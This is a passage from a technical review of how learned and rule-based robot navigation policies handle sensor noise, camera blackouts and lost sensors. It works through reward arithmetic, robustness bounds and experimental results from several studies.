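Driving blind earns more reward, even though it causes more than twice as many crashes. The algorithms discount future rewards by 1% per step, which reduces the penalty for a full timeout to about 0.79 but doesn't change the ranking.

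The incentive is even clearer in a single decision. Suppose a robot enters a zone with 40 steps left, and driving on would end the run within ten steps, either at the goal or in a crash. Standing still costs 40/50 = 0.8. Driving on costs 10/50 = 0.2 and then brings either +1 or −1. If p is the chance of reaching the goal, the two choices are equal when

p − (1 − p) − 0.2 = −0.8

which gives p = 0.2. Driving on is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 20%, so the reward can favour a move that ends in a crash almost four times out of five.

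The clean-trained policy stopped as a side effect of its training. The reward doesn't explain the stop, since the training included no noisy zones. Wisniewski and colleagues call stopping a "safe" strategy, but they also suggest that the noisy readings fell outside the range the policy was trained on, and this second explanation fits the training better. One possible cause is that strong noise makes some walls look very close, so a policy trained to avoid walls slows down, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

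Changing the crash penalty can reverse the ranking. If a crash costs C instead of 1, the total rewards over the 100 runs are

stopping: 26 − 24C − 50

driving blind: 49 − 51C

The two options earn the same when 27C = 73, or at a penalty C of about 2.7, and stopping earns more at higher penalties. In the single decision, a penalty of 2.7 raises the required chance of success from 20% to 57%, and a penalty of 10 raises it to 85%.

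This calculation assumes that the behaviour of both policies stays fixed. A policy trained with a higher crash penalty would behave differently, and might become so cautious that it timed out in ordinary clutter. Researchers could instead lower the timeout penalty. With the crash penalty left at 1, stopping earns more reward if the timeout penalty is below 0.08.

Some researchers already use rewards of this kind. The lidar policy in *Immersive Explainability* (2025) gains 20 for reaching the goal and loses 20 for a crash but only 1 for a timeout. If those values applied to the plotted runs, ignoring that policy's small penalties for time and jerky motion, stopping would average −0.10 and driving blind −0.40. Test scores can have the same flaw as the Cranfield reward. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) rates navigation policies with a score that gives −1 for both a crash and a timeout,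 so a developer who chose a policy by that score alone would have no reason to prefer one that stops.

### A mathematical limit on the loss

Wisniewski and colleagues treat their zones as an example of a "state-adversarial Markov decision process". *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced this model. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the policy observes the true state s of the world, chooses an action, and receives a reward as the world moves to a new state. In the adversarial version, something replaces s with a false state from a permitted set B(s) before the policy observes it. The policy chooses its action based on the false state, and the world's next state depends on that action and the true state. The "adversary" can be an attacker, a faulty sensor or, in the Cranfield maze, a zone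 on the floor.

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a fixed policy can lose under the worst permitted errors:

largest loss in value ≤ α × largest D

The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the policy can expect from there. D is the "total variation distance" between the policy's action probabilities for the true state and for the false one. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a policy turns left with a probability of 70% on the true reading and 40% on the false one, and otherwise turns right, D is 0.3. The constant is

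α = 2 × (1 + γ / (1 − γ)²) × largest reward

where γ is the discount factor and the largest reward ignores the sign. The theorem justifies a training method in which the algorithm penalises a policy for changing its action probabilities when small errors appear in the readings. If those probabilities barely change, the loss in value must be small.

The limit is too loose to explain the Cranfield results. With γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, α is about 19,800. The total reward of a run in the maze is between about −2 and 1, so a policy can't lose more than about 3, and the theorem adds information only if D is below about 0.00015. For a policy whose speed commands vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the noise could then shift the average command by no more than about 0.04 mm/s. A policy with no randomness gets no useful guarantee either, because any change in its command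 raises D to 1.

The theorem also does not predict the type of failure. A policy that stops in a zone and one that speeds up may both have a D of 1, although the first causes a timeout and the second may cause a crash. To predict which will happen, an engineer has to know which command the false reading produces.

Blackouts are a further difficulty because Zhang and colleagues consider limited measurement errors that leave the reading meaningful, while a black frame looks the same everywhere in the maze. D could stay small only if the policy responded to a black frame much as it does to every clear frame. It would then respond to all clear frames in much the same way, and couldn't steer around obstacles.

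Zhang and colleagues also show that no single policy always does best in every state under the worst errors, so a designer may have to give up performance in some states to protect it in others. They report that adding corrupted readings to training often makes it unstable or harms performance, which is consistent with TD3's results at Cranfield. But making a policy robust to bad readings doesn't always worsen its performance on good ones. In several of their test environments, penalising changes in the action probabilities improved performance even without errors.

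### Later tests of blackouts, noise and lost cameras

The length of a blackout matters as well as its severity. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems that follow written instructions or search for an object indoors. One test replaced camera frames with black ones at random. The success rate fell by 22% to 27% for three systems that rely on colour images alone. Of two systems that also use depth, one had a 15% fall and the other had none. These tasks involve more than avoiding obstacles, so the figures are not directly comparable with Cranfield's, but the smaller losses make sense because the picture returns after an isolated black frame and the system can correct its course. A robot that stops inside a Cranfield zone never regains its sensor input.

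Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* that performance in driving simulators generally depended more on the proportion of corrupted frames than on how badly each was corrupted. When they corrupted up to five sensors of a car driven by DreamerV3, the car's score often fell to zero or below.

Their remedy uses DreamerV3's predictions. Before the world model takes in a new reading, it predicts its internal summary of the scene. A faulty sensor tends to produce a large gap, which they call "surprise", between this prediction and the summary after the reading. If the car has several sensors, the program discards those that cause the most surprise. If it has only one camera, the program compares each frame with the model's reconstruction of it, ignores frames that differ too much, and continues from the model's predictions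 until a usable frame arrives. The modified system kept much more of its score as sensors failed.

Clean-trained DreamerV3 stopped in the Cranfield zones despite its memory, perhaps partly because the standard version updates its summary of the scene with every frame, including black ones. A blackout can therefore corrupt information that would have led the robot to the goal. If the robot ignores bad frames instead, its predictions drift away from reality and can't include an obstacle that the camera has never seen. Zollicoffer and colleagues report driving scores rather than separate crash and timeout rates, so it is hard to tell how often their method would drive a robot blind into something. *InFeR* (2025) is more cautious and treats sensor failure as a fault that a robot can detect but not recover from.

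A robot can also stop and look for a direction in which it can still see. In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, Rehberg and Alexis (2026) trained a drone policy to do this. The software combines images from all the drone's depth cameras into one map of distances in every direction. A second map, the "validity mask", marks each direction 1 if a camera covers it and 0 otherwise. The policy can therefore distinguish empty space from missing data, which a Cranfield policy had no explicit way to do.

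The reward also differs from Cranfield's in that it is higher when the drone moves in directions its cameras cover. When its only active camera pointed away from the goal, the drone turned on the spot until the camera faced the right way, then moved off. In another flight, Rehberg and Alexis switched from the active camera to one facing the opposite way. The drone stopped, turned about 180° and continued.

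They also switched off one camera at random in the middle of simulated runs:

| Cameras at the start | Success, all working | Crashes, all working | Success, one lost | Crashes, one lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 9% | 74% | 15% |
| 3 | 91% | 6% | 85% | 10% |
| 4 | 94% | 4% | 92% | 5% |

The losses were modest and shrank as the number of cameras grew. But at least one camera always kept working, so these tests don't show what the drone would do if every camera failed.

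The validity mask, which marks missing readings, raised the policy's success rate only when Rehberg and Alexis also trained the network to reconstruct both maps from its internal summary. The policy succeeded in 76% of runs without the mask, 66% with the mask alone, and 88% with the mask and reconstruction training. Adding the mask alone did reduce crashes slightly, from 12% to 10%.

Learned systems can also differ greatly under the same noise. Tan and Lam (2026), in *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters*, simulated the errors of a common depth camera in cluttered scenes. The success rate of ViPlanner, a network that predicts a path for the robot to follow, fell from 81.4% to 25.6% in the easier scenes and from 60.6% to 17.1% in the harder ones. NavDP, a larger network for the same task, stayed at about 93% and 89%.

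Tan and Lam's own system combines small networks with a hand-written calculation that turns depth readings into a map of obstacles. The same camera noise didn't reduce its success in clutter either, but the system failed under stronger noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 × distance², or 0.8 m at 4 m. They traced the failure to the hand-written calculation and restored normal performance by replacing each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood.

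*Towards End to End Motion Planning and Execution for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) tested a learned policy on a simulated underwater vehicle in fog, with noise on every sensor except the sonar. Successes rose from 2 to 8 out of 20 runs in one unfamiliar area and fell from 12 to 8 out of 20 in another. With so few runs, chance could account for much of either change.

Reactive rules have had fewer tests of this kind. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) simulated a robot with a potential-field controller and five range sensors. Some runs had mild noise, and in others readings had a 30% chance of dropping out at each time step. The robot never hit anything, but this is only weak evidence that the rule is robust, because the 20 m square arena held just eight round obstacles and a lost reading usually returned at the next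 step. Lost readings did not return this quickly in the Cranfield zones.

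## An office robot whose learned policy withstood lidar noise better than the rules

The Cranfield maze experiment did not compare the learned policies with a reactive rule. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) tested learned and reactive controllers in the same simulated office buildings with the same noisy lidar. As the noise grew, the learned policies kept working while the reactive rules degraded heavily, contrary to the usual claim.

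The simulated robot has a 64-beam lidar covering 220°, or about one beam every 3.5°. Five times a second, the controller sets a forward speed of up to 1 m/s and a turning rate of up to 1 radian per second. Chiang and colleagues at Google trained two end-to-end policies. The point-to-point policy drives to a nearby goal that may be around a corner. The path-following policy follows a longer route that a classical planner supplies using a map of the building.

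The point-to-point policy receives the last three scans, each with the distance and direction to the goal. These 198 numbers pass through layers of 50, 20 and 10 units. Those sizes imply about 11,200 weights and offsets, roughly a fiftieth as many as in Tai and colleagues' network.

### A search over rewards and network sizes

Researchers usually choose the reward for reinforcement learning by hand. AutoRL chooses it by trial and error. It first trains many policies with differently weighted rewards and keeps the weights whose policy best completes the task. It then keeps that reward fixed, varies the network's layer sizes, and selects the network that earns the most reward. Each policy trained for 5 million steps, which took about 12 hours. Training 1,000 policies, 100 at a time, took 12 days.

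The winning point-to-point reward gives 16.1 for reaching the goal and deducts 0.12 for a collision. At every step it deducts 0.45 and another 0.33 for each metre left to the goal, and adds 0.67 for each metre between the robot and the nearest obstacle. Because the collision penalty is so small, the policy probably learned to avoid obstacles from the reward for keeping its distance from them and from the goal bonus it would lose by crashing.

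### Success in three unseen buildings

Chiang and colleagues trained the policy on a 23 × 18 m floor with no moving obstacles. The three test buildings, based on real office plans, were 7 to 30 times larger in area. The researchers repeated each test 100 times, with point-to-point goals 5 to 10 m away.

The researchers compared the AutoRL policy with two reactive rules, potential fields and the dynamic window approach, and with two other learned policies. One learned policy used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm with hand-tuned settings. The other used behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning, to copy a potential-field driver.

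| Point-to-point controller | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| AutoRL policy | 89% |
| Hand-tuned reinforcement learning | 86.5% |
| Dynamic window approach | about 71% |
| Behaviour cloning | about 70% |
| Potential field | about 52% |

The last three figures are estimates based on Chiang and colleagues' report that AutoRL was 26%, 27% and 71% more successful than these controllers. These percentages appear to be relative increases, because the paper describes a path-following result of 98.7% as 23% higher than 80%. The gap between AutoRL and the hand-tuned policy is small enough to be due to chance.

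The cloned policy apparently did better than the potential-field driver it copied. It was trained only on the driver's successful runs, so it had no examples of the driver getting stuck.

AutoRL succeeded in 98.7% of path-following runs, compared with 88.3% for hand-tuned reinforcement learning and 80% for the rule-based dynamic window approach. The rule-based method mostly failed by hitting walls or stopping in local minima, especially where the route passed close to an obstacle. The hand-tuned policy kept switching between forward and reverse, which is risky for a robot whose lidar doesn't cover the area behind it.

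These results probably include noise. Unless they specified otherwise, Chiang and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 m to every lidar reading, and smaller errors to the robot's position and motion. Some of the gap between the learned policies and the rules may therefore come from noise rather than clutter.

### Lidar noise of up to a metre

For the noise test, Chiang and colleagues put 20 simulated pedestrians in the building and varied one source of error at a time. They raised the standard deviation of the lidar noise to 1 m, more than three times the robot's radius. Both AutoRL policies withstood this noise, but potential fields and the dynamic window approach succeeded much less often, with or without a planned route.

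Chiang and colleagues also describe the hand-tuned policy as robust to noise, although elsewhere they call its performance in noisy conditions subpar. If it was robust, the AutoRL search can't be the main reason the learned policies withstood the noise. The noise test left out the cloned policy, which had the same network structure as the AutoRL policy but was trained on a rule's commands. Including it would have helped to separate the effect of the network from that of reinforcement learning.

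Their explanation for the rules' losses is that both depend on clearance, the distance to obstacles. Suppose the robot is in an open area where all 64 beams should read 3 m. The lowest of 64 independent random errors averages about −2.34 standard deviations, so

average nearest reading = 3 − 2.34 × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in metres. With noise of 0.3 m, the nearest reading averages 2.3 m. With noise of 1 m, it averages 0.66 m, and about three scans in four contain at least one reading below 1 m. A rule that uses the nearest reading therefore reacts to an obstacle that isn't there.

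The earlier potential-field example had a repulsion gain of 4 and an influence distance of 2 m. A wall 3 m away produces no push, and neither does a reading of 2.3 m. A false reading of 0.66 m produces a push of 9.3, while a goal 5 m away pulls with a force of 5. If the false obstacle is straight ahead, the robot backs away from empty floor. A fifth of a second later, a different beam will probably have the lowest reading, and the push will come from another direction.

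Although the rule is fully predictable, with these gains it would fail abruptly. It would work almost normally at 0.3 m of noise and be close to useless at 1 m, even though the scan would still contain plenty of information about the room.

The dynamic window approach is less sensitive to a single false reading because it checks each arc separately. With braking at 0.5 m/s², a false obstacle 0.66 m along an arc lowers the permitted speed to 0.81 m/s, which is not much below the robot's maximum. But noise affects the clearance score of every arc and can also make real obstacles seem farther away. If only one beam hits a chair leg 0.5 m away, that beam has about a one-in-six chance of reading more than 1.5 m.

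A neural network can combine the same readings in a way that is less sensitive to noise, because its first-layer units add up weighted inputs and can therefore calculate averages. If each distance has an error of 1 m, the average of all 192 distances in three scans has an error of about 0.07 m (1/√192). A unit that averages eight neighbouring beams over three scans has an error of 0.20 m and still indicates roughly where the obstacle is. The robot moves at most 0.4 m between the first and third scans, so they show nearly the same scene.

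Training on noisy scans should favour such weights, because a network that relied on single beams would often swerve for no reason. Chiang and colleagues didn't examine the weights, so this is plausible but unconfirmed. It is consistent with the tests in *3D RL-DWA*, where noise reduced the hybrid controller's path completion by nearly 30% with 15 distance readings, but by only about 15% with 25.

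### Whether a filter could have rescued the rules

An engineer could program the same averaging directly. If the program divided the 64 beams into eight blocks and averaged each block over three scans, the nearest block in the open area would read 2.71 m on average, even with 1 m of noise. The potential field in the example would then produce no push.

Averaging can also hide thin obstacles. Each block covers about 28°. If one of its beams hits a chair leg at 1 m and the other seven hit a wall at 3 m, the average is 2.75 m. A network that averages its inputs can have the same problem, although training can adjust the weights to suit the obstacles it encounters.

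Chiang and colleagues didn't test the rules with filtered scans. Tan and Lam restored their hand-written obstacle calculation with a simple median filter, and the vector field histogram builds up evidence over many readings. The AutoRL results therefore don't show that every reactive rule is fragile. The comparison was also uneven because the learned policy came from a search over many candidates, while Chiang and colleagues describe no similar search for the rules' settings.

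### Errors that averaging does not remove

The AutoRL policies were trained with lidar noise at the default level of 0.3 m. They withstood more than three times as much in testing, but it was the same kind of noise. No version was trained on clean scans for comparison, so the test can't show how much of their robustness came from training with noise.

The noise was also independent, meaning that an error in one beam gave no information about the error in the next. Real errors can be shared. For example, a badly calibrated scanner may make every distance too long. If r is the correlation between any two errors, the average of 192 readings has an error of

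σ × √(r + (1 − r)/192)

The table applies this to the open area with 1 m of noise.

| Correlation between errors | Average nearest reading in one scan | Error when averaging three scans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 m | 0.07 m |
| 0.2 | 0.90 m | 0.45 m |
| 1 | 3.00 m | 1.00 m |

As the beams' errors become more correlated, false obstacles become less of a problem for the rule and the network benefits less from averaging. If all the beams share the same error, averaging gives the network no advantage. Independent noise is therefore the kind of degraded sensing that most favours a network with many inputs.

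No beam failed completely in these tests either. If the lidar returned the same value for every beam, three scans would contain no more information than one. The Cranfield tests came closer to that case, with much larger errors on fewer readings and no past scans to compare. The Cranfield policies' failures are compatible with AutoRL's success because the two tests removed very different amounts of information.

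Chiang and colleagues also tried their policies on a real Fetch robot. The robot followed an 80 m route three times without a collision, but turned more than in simulation, probably because of the delay between sensing and moving. The only real-world failures they observed involved obstacles the lidar couldn't detect, such as human feet below its beams.

### A similar test in crowds

A newer experiment found a similar pattern with much less noise. In *Don't Risk It!*, Pulicken, Nanwani and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot crossing a lobby with 35 or 45 pedestrians, then added independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm to its lidar readings.

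DRIP, the paper's own system, uses a neural network to predict how close the robot will come to an obstacle on each of many possible short paths, and how uncertain that prediction is. A hand-written procedure similar to the dynamic window approach then picks a path. SCOPE also uses a network to predict where obstacles will be, but it turns the predictions into a cost map for a planner. TEB is a hand-written local planner that bends a short path around obstacles.

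| Success rate in Pulicken and colleagues' tests | 35 people, no added noise | 35 people, 5 cm noise | 45 people, no added noise | 45 people, 5 cm noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window approach | 79% | 38% | 74% | 52% |
| TEB | 71% | 30% | 76% | 20% |
| SCOPE | 80% | 66% | 78% | 64% |
| DRIP | 87% | 82% | 85% | 86% |

With 35 people, errors of a few centimetres halved the dynamic window approach's successes, even though the scans still showed almost everything in the room. According to Pulicken and colleagues, the noise repeatedly triggered emergency braking. The robot's average speed fell from 0.36 to 0.20 m/s. TEB's average path grew from 5.5 to 18 m as noise destabilised its calculations. With only 50 runs in each noisy condition, the dynamic window approach's better result in the denser crowd may be due to chance.

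Even with 1,000 beams, 5 cm of noise makes the nearest reading only about 16 cm too short on average, so false obstacles in open space can't be the whole explanation. But in a dense crowd, an error of that size on both sides of a narrow gap can make the gap look too small for the robot.

DRIP lost five percentage points in one crowd and gained one in the other. Pulicken and colleagues say that noisy scans make DRIP's network less certain, which raises the estimated risk of paths through crowded areas and steers the robot toward emptier ones. Because DRIP still uses hand-written path selection, its results suggest that the dynamic window approach is weak in how it judges clearance rather than in its search over short arcs. DRIP also receives the past second of scans, and much of its training data came from real robots with real sensor noise.

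This experiment doesn't quite repeat the AutoRL comparison, because neither DRIP nor SCOPE is an end-to-end policy. The noise test excluded DRL-VO, the study's reinforcement-learned policy, because the simulator gave it the pedestrians' exact positions and speeds. SCOPE's losses show that adding a neural network doesn't by itself make a system robust to noise.

### Simple rules and position errors

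Some hand-written rules cope with bad readings better than others. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls, 2018) tested a family of rules designed for robots with very little computing power. A robot running a bug algorithm drives straight toward the goal until it meets an obstacle, then follows the obstacle's edge until some condition for leaving is met.

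In the simplest version, Com, the robot leaves the obstacle as soon as the way to the goal is clear. Com1 also records how far the robot was from the goal when it met the obstacle, and the robot leaves only once it is closer than that. Alg2 adds a list of places where the robot has met obstacles, and the robot reverses direction if it returns to one. In Bug2 and Alg1, the robot leaves the obstacle only where it crosses the straight line from start to goal.

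In 200 randomly generated indoor layouts with perfect position information, Com reached the goal about 60% of the time and the other four about 90%. Com often drove in loops because it had no memory of where it had been.

McGuire and colleagues then made the robot estimate its position from noisy speed measurements, so errors built up as it drove. All five rules got worse, but Com declined most gradually. It was the most successful once the speed noise exceeded 0.05 m/s, although its success rate eventually fell to 40%. Com uses the estimated position only to work out the direction of the goal. The other rules also compare the estimate with remembered places or distances, so the errors affect their decisions about when to leave a wall.

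This resembles the adaptability-safety trade-off, though no neural networks were involved. The features that helped a rule escape from rooms also gave it more ways to fail. But extra features didn't always make a rule more fragile. When McGuire and colleagues added noise only to the measured distance to the goal, Com1's success rate fell to about 60%, roughly the same as Com's. Alg2 was less affected because it could still recognise places it had been. It was also barely affected when the robot sometimes failed to recognise a place or recognised the wrong one.

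These tests show that a sensing error can do more damage when it accumulates. Chiang and colleagues' AutoRL policies also coped with position noise, but those errors varied randomly around the true position rather than growing over time. The bug-algorithm tests added no noise to the sensors used for following walls, so they don't show how those algorithms would cope with a noisy lidar.

### Learned methods that failed despite training with noise

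Training a policy on noisy readings doesn't guarantee that it will learn to handle them. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, trained and tested navigation policies on 64 lidar readings with independent noise. Two of the three methods failed as the noise grew.

All three methods learn from the robot's own attempts. If a robot aims for point B but ends up at point C, goal-conditioned supervised learning, or GCSL, treats the run as a correct demonstration of how to reach C. A weighted version, W-GCSL, emphasizes the more useful demonstrations. The third method, GCSL-NF, also uses the failure to reach B as evidence against the actions the robot took.

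In these tests the goal was itself a lidar scan, the one the robot would record at its destination. W-GCSL rewards the robot when its current scan is close enough to the goal scan, with closeness measured as

distance = √(sum of the 64 squared differences)

The robot gets the reward if this distance is below 0.1. At the lowest noise level tested, each reading has an error of about 0.025. Noise alone moves a scan by about 0.025 × √64 = 0.2, so even a robot in exactly the right place usually gets no reward. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues calculate that the share of rewarded cases falls from about 64% to 3%.

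This distance formula makes the noise eight times larger than the error in a single reading, while averaging 64 independent readings would make it eight times smaller. So noise that an AutoRL network could average out removed most of W-GCSL's training signal. AutoRL avoided this because its reward depends on the robot's actual state, such as its distance from the goal and from obstacles, rather than on a comparison of noisy scans.

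Plain GCSL has no such reward, but its goals are past scans, so noise corrupts the examples it learns from. Its policies ended up giving nearly equal probability to every action. GCSL-NF learns its own measure of closeness, treating two scans as close if the robot recorded them within a few steps of each other. Random noise doesn't change the order in which the robot recorded the scans, so GCSL-NF kept learning under mild and moderate noise. With noise of 0.075 per reading, GCSL-NF too improved only marginally during training.

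## Losing one camera or all of them

A robot with several sensors can often manage without one of them if its policy has learned to use the rest. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. If the policy can get nearly all the reward using the camera alone, it may learn very little about driving by lidar, and the robot will then fail when it loses the camera.

### Switching sensors off during training

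In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) proposed a remedy called Sensor Dropout, which switches off whole sensors at random during training. They adapted it from dropout, a standard technique that switches off individual units of a network.

Their simulated racing car has a laser scanner with 19 beams, a front camera, and a set of ten physical measurements, such as speed and position on the track. The program picks at random from the seven combinations that leave at least one of these three sensors on, so each sensor is off about 43% of the time. A network that steered by the camera alone would drive badly whenever the camera was off, so training favours weights that can steer by any of the three.

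Switching off a sensor also shrinks the sums that reach the next layer of the network. To compensate, the program multiplies the remaining inputs by the total number of inputs divided by the number still on. The camera supplies 87.9% of the inputs to that layer, so when it is off, the program multiplies the others by about 8.3. The car's software therefore has to detect which sensor has failed. Liu and colleagues assume it has already done so, which makes their test easier than one in which a camera goes black without warning.

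With mild random noise added to the readings, the score of the policy trained with Sensor Dropout fell by 9.8%, compared with 51.7% for the baseline. The abstract rounds these figures to a reduction "from 50% to 10%". The baseline consisted of three separate policies, one per sensor, and another network that chose between them, so the comparison mixes the effect of Sensor Dropout with the effect of combining the sensors in one network.

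A better test of the method blocked sensors at random. The combined network did poorly without any dropout, better with ordinary dropout, and best with Sensor Dropout, which even let it drive on the physical measurements alone. However, Sensor Dropout slightly lowered its final score in training. The track had no obstacles or other cars, so the test measured staying on the road rather than avoiding collisions.

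Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025) also drop random subsets of sensors during reinforcement learning, to prepare robots for sensors that wear out (*Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*).

Randomly dropping sensor inputs during training doesn't always stop a network from relying on one sensor. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a real two-armed robot on six tasks, such as closing a zipper, and tested each task five times. An ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 trials. When the researchers blanked all three cameras for a random 10% of the policy's decisions, each of which sets a short sequence of movements, it succeeded in only 2 of 30.

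Their own method estimates which input the network relies on most and switches it off. It also adds a term to the training score that rewards equal reliance on all inputs. This policy succeeded in 15 of 30 trials with the blackouts and 15 of 30 without them. A version that dropped inputs at random, without the extra term, succeeded in 4 of 30 trials with working cameras. By the end of its training, vision accounted for 95% of its measured reliance on inputs.

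With five trials per task, small differences mean little. The experiment also can't separate the effect of choosing which input to drop from the effect of the extra term. The extra term had already evened out the network's reliance on its inputs before any dropping began, so it may account for much of the result.

### How imitation errors grow over a run

Many navigation policies learn by imitation, which can go wrong even when every sensor works. If a teacher always drives down the middle of a corridor, its recordings contain no examples of steering away from a wall. When the policy drifts toward a wall, its sensor readings no longer resemble its training data, so it makes a larger error and drifts further.

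Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how far this can go. If a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations its teacher encounters, the expected number of errors over a run of T steps can be as high as

T² × ε

Suppose a run has 600 commands and the policy errs on average once in 10,000 commands. If every error stayed isolated, there would be 0.06 errors per run on average. But if the robot never recovers from its first error, all its later commands are wrong too. About 6% of runs would contain an error, with about 300 commands left on average, so there would be about 18 errors per run, averaged over all runs. The formula's upper limit is 36.

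Errors can grow even faster when commands vary continuously, as speeds and headings do. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the robot's dynamics are stable. It also gives preliminary evidence that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of situations prevent this.

Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects examples of the situations the policy gets into. The teacher drives first, and the program trains a policy on the recordings. The policy then drives while the teacher supplies the command it would have given in each situation. The program adds these corrections to the recordings, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats the process.

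With enough rounds, the extra cost grows only in proportion to

u × T × ε

where ε is now the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that a single error can cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If recovering takes the equivalent of ten wrong commands, the example gives 10 × 600 × 0.0001 = 0.6 errors per run instead of 18.

Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game whose track floats in space. A policy trained only on a human driver's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 training rounds.

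In a *Super Mario Bros.* simulator, plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The teacher always jumped from some distance away, so it never demonstrated what to do right next to one. These missing examples caused the failure, though it looks like a local minimum, where balanced forces hold a robot in place. Policies trained with DAgger learned to get free.

DAgger does not prepare a policy for a dead camera, however, unless something also blanks the camera during training.

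### A network wired like a fly's brain

In *FLYNN*, Wang and Chen (2026) built a navigation network from the connectome, or wiring diagram, of a fruit fly's brain. They report that it kept working after total vision loss, while hand-designed networks, including some trained with camera dropout, largely failed.

Mahzarnia and Jamshidi added a lidar to this network. The lidar's 32-beam scan enters through 37 neurons that, in the fly, carry signals from vibration-sensitive bristles on the head. The researchers compared the result with three other networks that use the same scan: EfficientNet, MobileNet and SmallWorld. The first two are convolutional networks, a standard design for images that looks for the same small patterns across a picture, and both feed into a memory layer. SmallWorld has about as many units as the fly network but artificial wiring. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi also retrained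 a copy of Wang and Chen's network without lidar.

All the networks learned to imitate VFH\* through four rounds of DAgger. VFH\* is a hand-written method that adds a short look-ahead to the vector field histogram. The two convolutional networks had camera and lidar dropout during training, but the fly networks and SmallWorld did not.

The simulated robot had 12 seconds to cross a 14 × 14 m arena with 20 randomly placed obstacles. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi tested it with both cameras working, the left one off, the right one off, and both off, each with the lidar on and with it off. A camera that was off returned all zeros. They ran every network on the same 500 random layouts in each condition. A separate test replaced the familiar checkerboard surfaces with photorealistic textures.

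| Success rate, with lidar on where fitted | Both cameras on | Left off | Right off | Both off | New textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly network with lidar | 96.6% | 73.4% | 91.6% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| Fly network without lidar | 95.2% | 83.4% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 29.2% |
| MobileNet | 86.6% | 85.4% | 62.6% | 56.6% | 0% |
| EfficientNet | 85.2% | 59.2% | 66.0% | 44.6% | 0% |
| SmallWorld | 88.8% | 71.0% | 62.4% | 53.0% | 7.4% |

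When both cameras were lost, every network's success rate fell by 30 to 42 percentage points, but none failed completely. One reason is that the robot still received the direction to the goal. In a fairly open arena, it can often reach the goal by heading straight for it and bumping past whatever is in the way. Even with the lidar off as well, the four lidar-equipped networks succeeded in 36% to 45% of runs. In the Cranfield camera tests, by contrast, the blackout also hid the goal.

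Short interruptions hurt performance much less. The fly network with lidar succeeded in 93.6% of runs when both cameras went black for one second in every four, and in 89.6% when they were black half the time. The best of the other lidar-equipped networks reached 84.4% and 73.6%.

The lidar results are the best evidence in the study that dropout training helps. When the lidar was switched off with both cameras working, EfficientNet lost 1 point and MobileNet about 3. The fly network lost 13 points and SmallWorld 17, and both had trained with the lidar always on. The fly network fell to 83.8%, well below the 95.2% of the copy that had never had a lidar, because it had come to depend on the added sensor. The convolutional networks may have lost less partly because they made little use of the lidar while their cameras worked.

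### An unfamiliar picture is worse than a black one

MobileNet failed on the new textures as completely as EfficientNet, and turning on the lidar helped neither. This was the most abrupt failure in the study, although every sensor was working.

A black image would have hidden the textures, and dropout had trained these networks to cope with missing images, though not with unfamiliar ones. Switching off both cameras would therefore probably have raised EfficientNet's success rate from zero to about 45% and MobileNet's to about 57%, the rates they reached when tested with both cameras off.

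The fly network, without any dropout training, still succeeded in 58.4% of runs on the new textures with lidar and 44.2% without it. Adding a working sensor can also lower the success rate. SmallWorld's fell from 26.8% with the lidar off to 7.4% with it on.

On the new textures, turning on the lidar cut SmallWorld's collisions from 44.9 to 4.7 per run, but the robot also reached the goal only about a quarter as often. The drop in collisions may therefore reflect more stalling rather than safer navigation.

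Success rates can mislead too, because a run counts as a success if the robot ends within 0.8 m of the goal, regardless of how many collisions it has had. With both cameras off, the fly network with lidar succeeded in 64.6% of runs and averaged 40.1 collisions per run, while the copy without lidar succeeded in 53.4% and averaged 13.9. For a robot working among people, the copy without lidar might be preferable despite its lower success rate.

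### Why losing the left camera differs from losing the right

With the lidar on, the fly network did 18 points worse with the left camera off than with the right one off, while MobileNet did 23 points better with the left one off. Nothing in the description of the arena favours one side, so a policy that used both cameras equally should have done about as well with either one off. Training seems to have left each network dependent on one camera, even though MobileNet's dropout training was meant to prevent this.

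Mahzarnia and Jamshidi considered whether the fly's anatomy was responsible, but they leave the cause open. The wiring diagram has slightly fewer of the relevant visual neurons on the left (2,208) than on the right (2,310). But a weak left side should hurt performance most when the robot has only its left camera, and the fly network did well in that condition.

The asymmetry also affects the overall ranking. Across the eight vision and lidar conditions, the fly network with lidar clearly beat its three lidar-equipped rivals in 17 of 24 comparisons. It clearly lost two, both to MobileNet with the left camera off. With lidar on and one camera off, the fly network succeeded in 82.5% of runs and MobileNet in 74%, averaged over the left and right cameras. If MobileNet's dependence on one side arose by chance, retraining it could reverse that dependence and remove both of MobileNet's wins.

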